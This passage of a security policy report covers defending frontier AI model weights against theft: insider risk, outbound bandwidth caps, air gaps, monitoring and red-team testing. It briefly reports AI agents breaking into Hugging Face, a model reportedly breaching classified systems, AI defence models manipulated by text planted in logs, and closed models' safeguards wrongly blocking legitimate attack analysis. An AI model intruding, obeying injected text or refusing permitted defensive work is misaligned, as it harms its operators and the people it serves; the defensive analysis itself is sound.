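A simple calculation shows how the number of people with access and the second approver together affect the risk. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has published a reliable rate at which AI staff turn against their employers. Suppose each person with access independently has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being turned by bribery, blackmail or ideology. With *n* people and a chance *p* for each, the probability of at least one turned person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least two is that figure minus *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), the probability of exactly one.

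| People with access | At least one turned in a year | At least two turned in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

If one person can steal the weights, cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 reduces the yearly risk by a factor of about 21. If two people must collude, the same cut reduces it by a factor of about 600, because 1,000 people form 499,500 possible pairs and 30 people form only 435. A second approver therefore adds much less protection in a company that has not reduced its access list. The risk also accumulates over time. With 30 people and the same yearly chance of each person turning, the probability that at least one turns within five years is about 14 per cent.

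The figures for two people are based on the assumption that any two turned people could work together. The true risk would be lower if they served different employers and never learned of each other, or if one of them lacked the right to approve the other's request.

The yearly risk could be much higher if employees' chances of helping with a theft are linked. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee will look for a second, and the first can tell it which colleague is in debt or angry with management. If the first recruit has a one in ten chance of bringing in an approver, the yearly risk for a group of 30 rises from 0.04 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A grievance shared by a whole team, such as one over a round of dismissals, could have a similar effect.

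Each person's chance of being turned may also rise as the group gets smaller. An attacker who can no longer choose among 1,000 people will concentrate on the remaining 30. If that raised each person's yearly chance to one in 30, the probability that at least one would be turned is about 64 per cent, almost the same as before the cut. This is an extreme case, and the company can vet and watch a small group more closely. Still, shortening the list probably helps less against a state that chooses its targets than against occasional disloyalty.

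The calculation does not cover stolen credentials, because an intruder who uses them needs no disloyal employee. An intruder who controls one employee's computer can make requests in that employee's name, and one who controls two employees' computers can also approve them. Physical security keys make this harder, and at SL2 RAND wants staff to use them for every sensitive action or at short intervals, such as every 60 seconds. RAND includes the 24-hour delay at SL4 because an intruder with several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

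Anthropic claims only that two-party control makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. It places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its 2025 standard.

### How small the group has to be

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND does not say how many experts took each side. Its own limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access fall between the two positions, and the groups of people with access can overlap.

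Under the illustrative figures, most of the reduction in risk comes from the first cuts. Going from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the yearly chance that at least one insider is turned from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, while going from 100 to 30 lowers it only to 3 per cent. The early cuts are also likely to be the easiest, since they mostly affect people who seldom use their access, while later ones affect people who need the weights for their daily work. Stopping near 100 and enforcing a second approval may be reasonable for a developer that fears a criminal group or a lone employee. The argument for going down to the low tens is stronger if the threat is a state that can recruit or hack two people, because the number of possible pairs keeps falling quickly.

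Narrow interfaces could settle part of the dispute. RAND says they can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity, because a researcher who uses a reviewed text service does not need to be on the short list. The draft SL5 standard applies the same idea to automated research. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the weight enclave. Only work that needs the weights directly happens inside, such as training, running the model and some interpretability research.

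The remaining restrictions will slow some staff more than others. A researcher who wants a chart or a summary can work on a server with limited output, but one who wants millions of the model's internal measurements has to analyse them on the server or in the isolated room instead of downloading them. Interpretability researchers and engineers who repair failed training runs will probably lose the most time. The people who write and maintain the interfaces also have to stay on the access list, so the number of people with access cannot fall to zero.

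Nobody has published a measurement of how much these limits slow research. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's August 2026 statement that raising security in the environments where it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was responding to its models' growing hacking abilities, so restricting staff could have a quite different effect on research.

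If a developer removes access before the new interfaces work, researchers will ask for exceptions, and managers under pressure to release a model will be inclined to grant them. A developer with a short deadline can immediately remove unused permissions and require a second approval, then take each research group off the access list when its replacement tools are ready.

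## Separating networks and limiting what can leave

A thief who gets past the access rules still has to move the weights to a machine outside the developer's control. Network measures make this harder by reducing the number of routes out of the cluster and slowing transfers over the rest. They work the same way whether the thief is an employee or someone using an employee's stolen login.

The table below lists the measures from quickest to slowest, with times for a cluster already in use. The times are inferred from the kinds of work involved, except the five years for the air gap, which is RAND's example. A developer still designing its cluster can put most of these measures in place sooner because it has no running jobs to move.

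| Measure | What changes | Work it interrupts most | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | Firewalls allow only listed connections between zones | Tools that read data across zones, software downloads | 2–6 months |
| Isolated management network | Administrators' connections get a network of their own | Remote repairs, suppliers' support | 3–9 months |
| Outbound cap in software | A gateway slows or blocks traffic above a limit | Backups, log collection, copying of results | Weeks for a loose limit, 6–12 months for a tight one |
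| Outbound cap in hardware | All outgoing data crosses a link that is physically slow | The same flows, plus copying of checkpoints between sites | 1–3 years |
| One-way links (data diodes) | Data can enter a zone but cannot leave by the same link | Anything that expects a reply, such as remote sessions | Months for one flow of data, 1–3 years for all of them |
| Air gap | The network has no connection to the outside world | Nearly all research and engineering | About 5 years |

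### Zones in an existing cluster

If every machine in a cluster can connect to every other machine, an intruder on a neglected test server can directly attack the storage system that holds the weights. Network segmentation divides the network into zones and controls the connections between them. A simple plan would put weight storage, training machines, research servers and office laptops in four zones, with firewalls between them that allow only connections on an approved list. Engineers can often set this up on their existing switches, without rewiring.

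Compiling the list of necessary connections takes longer than writing the rules. The team has to record traffic for several weeks, ask the owner of each connection whether it is needed, and run the new rules for a while in a mode that reports violations without blocking them. A rule that blocks a forgotten connection can stop a training run and leave thousands of chips idle, so the team will probably wait for a gap between runs to start blocking.

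Rules about outgoing connections matter most against theft. Under default-deny egress, a machine can reach only outside addresses that the company has approved, so a malicious program on it cannot simply connect to the attacker's server. The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports, from its author's own analysis of 70 breaches, that default-deny egress, login hardware and a rule that only approved programs can run could together have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 per cent of them. The share due to default-deny egress alone is unknown, and ordinary breaches may be a poor guide to the theft of a file measured in terabytes.

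A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can add two related rules by changing settings. One prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. The other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief with a stolen login cannot perform them from their own computer. Anthropic lists both among the weight security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report.

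Segmentation is weakest at the services that every zone needs. The login system, the monitoring software and the tools that install updates must all connect to the zone that holds the weights, and an intruder who takes over one of them can use its approved connections. Firewalls also have software flaws, and a state attacker with a stock of undisclosed flaws may get through several boundaries that would stop a criminal group.

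### The management network

Most data centre servers contain a small second computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, view its screen and reinstall its operating system, even when the main processor is off. Anyone who controls it can replace the server's software, including the programs meant to detect intruders.

To isolate the servers' management controllers, engineers put them on their own network and allow logins only from a few well-protected machines. If the controllers already have separate ports and cables, this mostly takes configuration changes. On some servers, management traffic shares a port with ordinary traffic, so technicians have to add cables and switches rack by rack. Repairs at night become slower because an engineer can no longer connect from a laptop at home. In a rented data centre, the management network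 usually belongs to the provider, so the developer has to negotiate the change.

The developer should finish this job before relying on any limit on outgoing data. Otherwise a thief may be able to bypass the limit by sending the weights out through the management network.

### The arithmetic of an outbound cap

An outbound traffic cap limits how much data can leave a zone per unit of time. The time that a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the cap:

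*T* = *P* × *b* / *R*

Here *P* is the number of parameters (individual weights), *b* is the number of bits per parameter, and *R* is the cap in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, or 2 TB. Sending it out at one gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| Cap | Whole file at 16 bits (2 TB) | Whole file at 4 bits (500 GB) | A tenth of the original file (200 GB) |
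|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 32 Mb/s | 5.8 days | 1.4 days | 14 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 100 kb/s | 5 years | 1.3 years | 6 months |

A careful developer should plan with the smaller file sizes, because an intruder inside the cluster could use its chips to reduce the weights' precision before sending anything. The last column assumes that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, as RAND advises. On that assumption, a cap has to be about 50 kb/s to keep a thief from taking this model within a year. RAND's SL3 target allows outgoing data equal to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size each year, or about 5 kb/s for this model. That is enough for roughly 160 tokens of text per second, which might suit a small research team.

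A public service needs far more outbound bandwidth. If it sends customers a million tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, it needs 32 Mb/s, and a lower cap would cut customers off. At that rate, the whole 2 TB file could leave in about six days. If the service sent each token as a number instead of as text, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would take 18 bits per token instead of 32. The developer could then lower the cap to 18 Mb/s, and copying the file out would take about ten days.

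Customers would notice if a thief took over the entire outgoing flow. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it would need 19 months to copy the 2 TB file, or about five months for the 4-bit version. The cap on a public service therefore gives much less protection than the same developer could achieve on a research cluster, but it still makes a faster theft easier to notice.

How well a cap on outbound data protects the weights depends on how large the model is compared with the output that has to leave. A trillion-parameter model that serves only the developer's own staff, at 16,000 tokens per second, needs about 0.5 Mb/s of outbound bandwidth. At that rate, copying out the 2 TB weight file would take a year. A model that mainly does research inside the company is therefore much easier to cap than a popular product.

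When a service is split between sites, the developer has to add up the caps on every site that holds a copy of the weights, because an intruder can copy from several sites at once. With ten sites, each needs only 3.2 Mb/s, and the full file would take 58 days to leave any one of them. But an intruder who has reached all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in six days.

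A cap also protects only large files. A 256-bit decryption key crosses a 100 kb/s link in less than three milliseconds, so the cap would not protect the weights if a thief already had an encrypted backup from elsewhere.

### Running a cap in software

In the software version, a program on the gateway (the machine through which traffic leaves the zone) counts the outgoing data and delays or blocks whatever exceeds the limit. Engineers can set a loose limit within weeks. Tightening it takes longer because they keep finding legitimate traffic that nobody had listed, such as backups, log files and large sets of experimental results. They have to move each flow inside the zone, shrink it, or grant it an exception.

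Anthropic's May 2025 report on its new security standard describes "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold weights, and calls them more experimental than its other measures. Security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025.

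The company also reported that to set the cap, its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. A developer that manages only a loose cap in its first few months would still gain that knowledge.

The account doesn't give the limit in bits per second, so outsiders cannot put Anthropic's cap into the formula. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a more recent commentary on the company's second Risk Report, notes that bandwidth limits are still among ten listed controls, but that the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic's experience is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer can run some kind of cap while serving the public, but weak evidence about how much theft the cap would prevent.

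RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and what they cost, but the arithmetic suggests they could all be right about different systems. On a cluster where researchers mostly read text and charts, a cap of 100 kb/s blocks little useful work, and copying out the full file would take years. On a busy public service, a cap high enough not to disturb customers would let the file out in days. The experts may also have had different attackers in mind. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's login, can raise a software limit, so the sceptics have a good argument against caps in software but a weaker one against caps in hardware.

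### Moving the limit into hardware

The simplest hardware cap is a connection physically limited to a low speed, such as an old network port that runs at 10 Mb/s or a serial cable that carries about 100 kb/s. A purpose-built device can enforce other limits, as long as nobody can change its settings over the network. To raise the cap, a thief would then have to enter the building or recruit someone who works there.

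RAND requires hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data at SL4. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues treat the hardware limit as a backstop that still holds when an intruder has defeated the other defences undetected. Each developer would choose its own rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They require the model to be much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and a developer that cannot meet this condition needs other controls.

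A developer can stay under the cap by reducing how much data leaves the weight zone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the zone, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. The developer can also shrink results before they leave, for example by removing the model's reasoning text from its answers or sending averages instead of raw measurements. In their most ambitious example, the protected model sends out only high-level plans for experiments, and less capable models outside the zone run the experiments.

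Installing the slow link takes less time than removing all the fast ones. A training cluster may have separate connections for storage, backup, monitoring and traffic to other sites, and a single forgotten cable would let data bypass the cap. Engineers have to move the traffic off each connection before technicians can trace and disconnect it. On a live public service, they also have to avoid long outages. One to three years therefore seems a reasonable estimate, even though the parts may be cheap.

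### One-way links

A strict outbound cap can also slow incoming data, because under the internet's usual transfer protocol the receiver keeps sending confirmations of what it has received. If it sends one 40-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,500 bytes, an incoming flow of 10 Gb/s produces about 130 Mb/s of outgoing confirmations, four times what the public service in the example needs for its answers.

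A data diode avoids this problem because it carries data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Ordinary transfer programs don't work across it. The sending side has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once, and the receiving side has to check each file but can't request missing pieces.

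A diode that points into the weight zone lets the developer bring in training data and code without opening a way out. One that points outwards lets the zone send its logs to the security team and blocks commands from outside, but it could also carry the weights out, so it needs a cap on how much data it can send. With a fast inward diode and a slow outward link, terabytes of data can enter while only a small amount of text can leave.

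A developer can buy a data diode for one purpose, such as importing datasets, and have it working within months. Converting everything else takes much longer because software installers, code repositories and remote sessions all need two-way connections, so engineers have to replace each tool or build an intermediary for it. Malicious code can also still enter through a diode along with the incoming data.

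### What an air gap demands of a training cluster

An air gap removes the remaining connections to the outside world. RAND's SL5 also calls for rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Someone can unplug a cluster in an afternoon, but a working air gap takes years because hundreds of people have to be able to keep developing models afterwards.

Thiergart and colleagues propose placing weight enclaves inside a larger SL5 network. The SL5 network has no connection to any external network but may join several data centres and offices through encrypted links. The enclaves have their own boundary within it. Code and queries can enter them from the SL5 network, and results can leave within the hardware cap.

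The developer first has to reproduce inside the SL5 network most of what its staff now get from the internet. That includes software libraries, code hosting, documentation, security updates and any AI assistants that run on another company's servers. New versions of each then have to be brought in regularly from outside, and someone has to check them before they enter.

The draft also allows only tested and signed code inside an enclave, with no interactive coding. At present, an engineer whose training run fails can open a session on the cluster, change a line and try again. Under the draft, the engineer would have to reproduce the fault outside the enclave, write a correction, and wait for it to be tested and signed. For illustration, if each attempt took two hours instead of five minutes, an eight-hour day would allow four attempts instead of 96. The developer therefore probably needs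 better automatic tests and good imitations of the enclave before it can switch over.

Each enclave must also fit in a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers have to be made on encrypted physical media. A developer that now spreads its work across rented data centres would need at least one site big enough for its largest training run.

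In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also moved the deadline for the first phase of its study from May to September so that the same people could work on more general security improvements.

By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. It reports that it explored the systems with the longest lead times for air-gapped work and ran real workloads in test environments to find out how much productivity would be lost. It plans to place some systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future", and has begun adding some of the necessary controls to its production systems.

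This is the best public sign that the groundwork can take less than RAND's five years, though it falls well short of an air-gapped laboratory. The prototype did not focus on equally strong physical security, and the update contains no figure for lost productivity. Running a finished model in isolation is also much easier than training one there, because nobody has to debug new training code every day. The company did not say in October whether it had changed its mind about the one to two years.

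### Training across several sites

Requiring each enclave to stay in one facility creates an unsolved problem for developers who train one model at several sites. Each site works on different data, and the sites regularly combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, one set of gradients is 2 TB, the same size as the weights.

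In the standard method, the sites combine gradients after every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send 2 TB every ten seconds, or 1.6 terabits per second. A cap of 100 kb/s is 16 million times lower. Compression can shrink the gradients, but no known method shrinks them by anywhere near that factor.

Couriers could carry the data instead. Thiergart and colleagues give what they call a speculative example, in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients on physical media once a day. Reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) may suit this better than other training because much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make on its own. But at ten seconds per step, the sites would go through 8,640 steps between exchanges. That is about 17 times the interval in DiLoCo, a low-communication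 training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. With so long an interval, the separate copies of the model might drift too far apart for the combined result to be useful.

A fast encrypted link between enclaves would make the courier unnecessary, but the draft does not allow one. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If nobody can, they write, the rule could severely limit or prevent training across sites. A developer that expects to need SL5 therefore has to choose between building one very large site and betting on research into training that rarely exchanges data between sites. It has to choose years ahead because the choice also determines where the power supply and buildings go.

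### How isolation fails

Attackers have repeatedly crossed air gaps by using the people and objects that move between the two sides. Stuxnet, the best-known case, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Investigators think infected USB drives carried it to computers with no internet connection, and RAND notes that it used at least four zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). In 2008, malicious code spread through classified US military networks. In 2010, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote that it had started with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East.

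Both cases involved small programs that travelled inwards. Someone stealing weights also has to get a very large file out, which is harder, but the rules for physical media can allow it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto discs and carried them out of the building. Those documents took up far less space than a frontier model, but drives now hold much more. A courier who spends an hour carrying a 2 TB drive moves data at an average of 4.4 Gb/s, far above any cap in the table.

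Carrying drives by approved courier is one of the most sensitive operations in an isolated laboratory. Encryption protects a lost or stolen drive only if the key travels separately. It does not stop the person who prepares the drive from writing a second one, so the developer needs to have two people present, count every drive and search anyone who leaves.

Data can also leave without anyone carrying it out if the network was never actually isolated. An engineer may connect a machine to two networks for a quick repair and forget to undo it, or a supplier may leave a remote support line in place. In 2026 developers learned that test environments they believed to be isolated could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes one case to a misconfiguration at a third party. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress,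 the earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months. In that time, a 10 Mb/s connection could have sent the 2 TB file in the example almost five times.

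## Monitoring for theft and testing the defences

Access rules and network limits mostly slow a thief down, so someone still has to notice the theft and cut the connection before the copy is complete. RAND asks for basic records at SL2 and for most active monitoring at SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes 262 controls for SL3, which a company should be able to introduce in stages within six to 12 months. Monitoring tools are quick to install because most are already on sale, but they take longer to become useful because the people who run them have to learn what normal activity looks like.

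### What a company can watch within months

The times in this table are estimates based on the kinds of work involved.

| What the company watches | Time to switch on | Time until alerts are dependable | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of the weight files | Days to weeks | 1–3 months | An approved program that reads the weights as usual and passes them on |
| New administrators, approvers and login devices | Weeks | 1–2 months | An intruder who uses rights that already exist |
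| Differences from a known-good system image | 1–3 months | 3–6 months | Code that runs only in memory, tampered official updates |
| Outgoing traffic | Weeks | 6–12 months | A theft slow enough to stay below the alarm level |
| Decoy files and accounts | Days to weeks | Almost at once | An intruder who recognises the decoys |

Monitoring naturally starts with reads of the weights. If the company has already moved its researchers to narrow interfaces, only a few programs need to open the files, so a read by anything else should trigger an alert from the first day.

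Changes in who controls the system are also rare enough to check one by one. They include a new administrator, a new approver, or a second phone registered to an employee's account. The security team can ring the person concerned, which is safer than sending a message that an intruder might answer.

At SL3, the company also keeps a read-only master copy, called a gold image, of all the software that protects the weights. It frequently compares the running copies with this image. A mismatch may come from an intruder or from an engineer's hasty repair. RAND wants the team to correct the mismatch in either case, because accidental changes also weaken the defences.

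RAND's warning signs in outgoing traffic include a jump in volume, unusually long connections, and large amounts of model output that no human could read, which could be pieces of the weights disguised as answers. Monitoring software should add up each user's activity over many sessions, and all users' activity over the same period, so that a thief can't hide by splitting the work between accounts. It should do this at the gateway and the weight storage, because the Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible at the data rates inside an AI cluster.

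Decoys, often called honeypots, can reveal an intruder without any data on normal behaviour. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use, with an alert if anyone opens it. Any login to a decoy account is also suspicious, because nobody uses it. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. An experienced intruder may recognise them, and an insider may have heard about them, so most staff should not know where they are. Still, they cost little and can be ready within weeks.

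### Protecting the logs and delaying changes

An intruder with administrator rights will try to erase the evidence. SL2 therefore requires log storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones, a setting many storage services offer. At SL4, hardware provides this protection, for example through a one-way link that carries the logs to a separate isolated network. With either measure, an intruder can still switch off logging at its source, so the team also needs an alert when a machine's logs stop arriving.

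SL4's 24-hour delay on changes to the weight interface works only if several people read the queue of proposed changes, including at weekends. The delay applies only to code changes, so it doesn't slow down someone who can already read the weights.

### Why monitoring matures slowly

Normal activity at an AI company changes with each project. Monitoring software can mistake a new training run, a product launch or a move to another data centre for theft if it has no data from a similar event. The software probably needs data from at least one full cycle of training and release before its traffic alerts are reliable, which takes months. If an intruder is already inside during those months, the software will treat the intruder's traffic as normal. A developer should therefore search its systems for intruders first. RAND calls this search a compromise assessment and recommends repeating it frequently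 from SL3 upward.

False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose the systems around the weights log a million events a day, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 false alerts take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. RAND's SL3 specifies a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the company's staff if that is more, and this team has to do all the other security work too. Raising the alarm threshold cuts the workload but lets a thief take more data without setting off the alarm. On a public service that normally sends 32 Mb/s, an alarm set at 10 per cent above normal would let a thief take 3.2 Mb/s, enough to copy a 2 TB file in 58 days.

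Reducing the variety of legitimate activity helps with both problems. At SL4, staff with sensitive access use devices that can do little beyond their intended job, so there is less harmless activity to sort through. Every communication with the weight systems must also match one of a small set of known uses. Analysts investigate anything else, then either add it to the set or treat it as a breach. RAND accepts that a company may not manage this for all its systems, but it should be workable for a weight zone with few users and interfaces.

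Finding analysts takes time. SL2 already requires a qualified team on call at all hours. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before holidays and illness. At SL3, at least one member of the team should have hands-on experience with state-level attackers, and at SL4 at least ten should.

### Cutting the connection in time

At one gigabit per second, a thief can copy out a 2 TB file in 4.4 hours, so an analyst who has to wait until morning for permission to cut the connection will be too late. The company should decide in advance who may disconnect what, and let the on-call analyst do it without asking. It can let software block large, fast transfers automatically.

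Managers may resist this because a false alarm can interrupt expensive work. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. One way to limit that loss is to cut the cluster's outside links but leave it running. A training run within a single site can usually continue for hours without the internet, although a public service goes down at once. The foundation also recommends written response plans specific to AI, including one for weight theft, and planning for long recoveries.

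The first alert may also look trivial. Criminal groups often break in and then pass their access to a second group that causes the serious damage. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher, who heads consulting at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, therefore recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent. This is sound advice, but it adds to analysts' workload.

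### How long capable intruders stay unseen

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median time between an intruder's entry and detection, known as dwell time, was 14 days across all cases, up from 11 a year earlier, and 122 days for espionage. The difference makes sense because criminals increasingly aim for immediate impact, while spies try to keep their access. In 48 per cent of all cases, the first evidence did not come from the victim's own monitoring.

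An intruder who spent all 122 days copying would need an average of only 1.5 Mb/s to take the 2 TB file. The real rate would have to be higher, because the intruder would spend part of that time finding the weights and gaining access to them. However, Mandiant can count only intrusions that someone eventually discovered, so its figures may leave out the most skilful ones.

Some intruders stay much longer. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that attackers install on network equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways. These devices usually can't run the security software that protects laptops and servers, and BRICKSTORM operates in memory, so comparing stored files with a gold image may not reveal it. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators can't tell how such an intruder got in or what left the network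 in the first ten months. Changing the setting takes minutes, but a developer that has 90 days of logs and stops deleting them in October 2026 will not have 400 days' worth until August 2027.

The intrusion through SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, shows how a state can get past several of these checks. The company says the attackers entered its network in September 2019. They hid a back door in an update to its Orion product, and customers began to receive that update in March 2020. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who compared their copy with the official version would have found no difference.

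The operation came to light in December 2020, 15 months after the first entry. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, had followed up an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. A developer can start monitoring for such events within weeks if someone has time to investigate each one.

### Rehearsing the theft

The simplest test is an automated program, included in RAND's SL4 benchmark, that runs inside the protected zone and constantly tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it succeeds, the zone has a leak. A developer can set up a basic version in weeks, well before meeting the rest of SL4. In 2026, an internet connection went unnoticed for about three months. Such a program might have revealed that kind of connection within a day.

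RAND also recommends that people attempt the theft manually, starting on the server that holds the weights and looking for unusual ways to get them out. This tests the outbound defences assuming an intruder has already got in. A rehearsal can use a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, so that nothing valuable gets out. The team should record how long the analysts take to notice the transfer and then to cut the connection. If the total is longer than the time needed to transfer the whole file, the company has to respond faster or lower its cap on outbound traffic.

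Outside testers, usually called a red team, are more likely to find what the company's own staff have overlooked. At SL2 an accredited firm must test the system before the company considers it secure. At SL3 RAND asks for an elite team with substantial funding, the system's design documents and source code, and an employee's login, so that the team can act as a disloyal insider. The testers attack each of SL3's two independent layers of security on its own, and if either fails, RAND counts the whole system as failed. The system can fail even if the testers never reach the weights, because a real attacker may already have a way through the other layer.

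Few commercial teams can imitate a state attacker. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The agencies would exploit undisclosed software flaws, break in physically, deceive staff and use insider logins, and the company would have to quickly fix any critical weaknesses they found. A developer can't arrange this alone, and the agencies might hold back their best methods, since an exercise could expose a secret flaw that they want to keep for their own operations.

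A test that the defences fail is more informative than one they pass, because it identifies a route that the company can close. A pass shows only that one team, with a given budget and set of methods, did not get through on that date. A defence that each exercise has an even chance of beating will still pass four independent exercises in a row one time in 16, so a year of clean quarterly results would leave considerable doubt. Testers also work within legal limits and cannot blackmail an engineer or spend two years placing an agent on the staff. Results go out of date quickly too, because each new interface or software update may open an untested route.

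### AI models that find and repair flaws

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before the defender can repair it. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the software's maker released a fix. Mandiant traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

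But its cases predate the models of spring 2026. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in long-established, essential software. It adds that Mythos reportedly breached some of the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, and warns of a transition period in which attackers may move faster than defenders can under their existing procedures.

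Defenders can use the same models to search their own code and write repairs. CSIS describes AI agents that check newly written code and fix its weaknesses, but says that the strongest results still come from controlled tests and pilots. Nevo expects defenders to adopt such tools more slowly than attackers, who can skip the evaluations, approvals and coordination that defenders need. The repairs may also contain mistakes. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 per cent of the time.

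Unlike most companies, an AI developer can test its own systems with its newest model before outsiders have access to that model. It still has to test and install each repair, and SL4's 24-hour delay would apply to repairs of the weight interface as well as to malicious changes. That delay is longer than the ten hours that *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives for getting from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit. It is probably safer to take the interface offline until the repair has passed review.

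Models can also help investigate alerts, but attackers can manipulate the models. CSIS describes how carefully worded text can make an AI defence system reveal confidential information or act against its owner. An intruder could write such text into the logs a model reads, so the model should not be able to close alerts or change access rights by itself.

The choice of AI model also affects how quickly a developer can investigate an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to models it could run without those restrictions. A developer can avoid that delay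 by choosing a model for investigations in advance and using it in rehearsals.

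## Vetting and watching the staff who keep access

Monitoring is weakest against people whose job is to handle the weights, because their ordinary work looks much like the first steps of a theft. Once a developer has cut its access list to tens of people, it can look closely at each of them before they get access and for as long as they keep it.

A private company can do a useful part of this vetting within weeks, but it has no access to intelligence files and much less access to police records than the government has. An applicant who lies on a company's form also usually risks only the job, whereas lying on a government clearance form is a federal crime.

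### What a company can do by itself

Commercial screening firms can check a person's identity, education, past jobs, court records and credit history, usually within a few weeks. These checks turn up convictions, heavy debts and invented qualifications. They are much less likely to find someone working for a foreign state, because intelligence services prefer recruits with a clean record, and records kept abroad are harder to verify.

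The company can also have staff declare outside jobs and investments, give notice of foreign travel, and report anyone who takes an unusual interest in their work. Lawyers and personnel staff can write these rules in a few weeks. A thief will lie on the forms, but an employee who hides a second job, for example, has broken a clear rule, so the company can suspend their access without first proving a theft.

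Honest employees need somewhere to report attempts to recruit or threaten them. Nevo recommends clear procedures for contacting government agencies about these attempts, and suggests that people who could undermine an important system on their own may eventually need special protection. A developer can name a contact person and agree on a procedure with the FBI long before any wider government programme exists.

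Exit procedures are equally quick to write. When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts at once, collect their devices and security keys, and replace any password or part of a split key they held. It should also review what they copied in the months before they resigned, because people who take files to a new employer often copy them before announcing their departure.

### Putting the warning signs together

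An insider threat program collects information that different departments hold about the same person. Suppose a manager knows that an engineer is angry about a missed promotion, the travel desk knows about an unexplained trip, and the security team has noticed large downloads. Each fact is ordinary on its own, so nobody will investigate unless one team sees all three.

The US government has required insider threat programs in agencies that handle classified information since Executive Order 13587, the first document in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Thiergart and colleagues describe a private-sector version that coordinates the information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources departments, and can suspend a person's access while it investigates warning signs. The NIST guidance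 they build on adds a senior official in charge, training for all staff and regular self-assessment.

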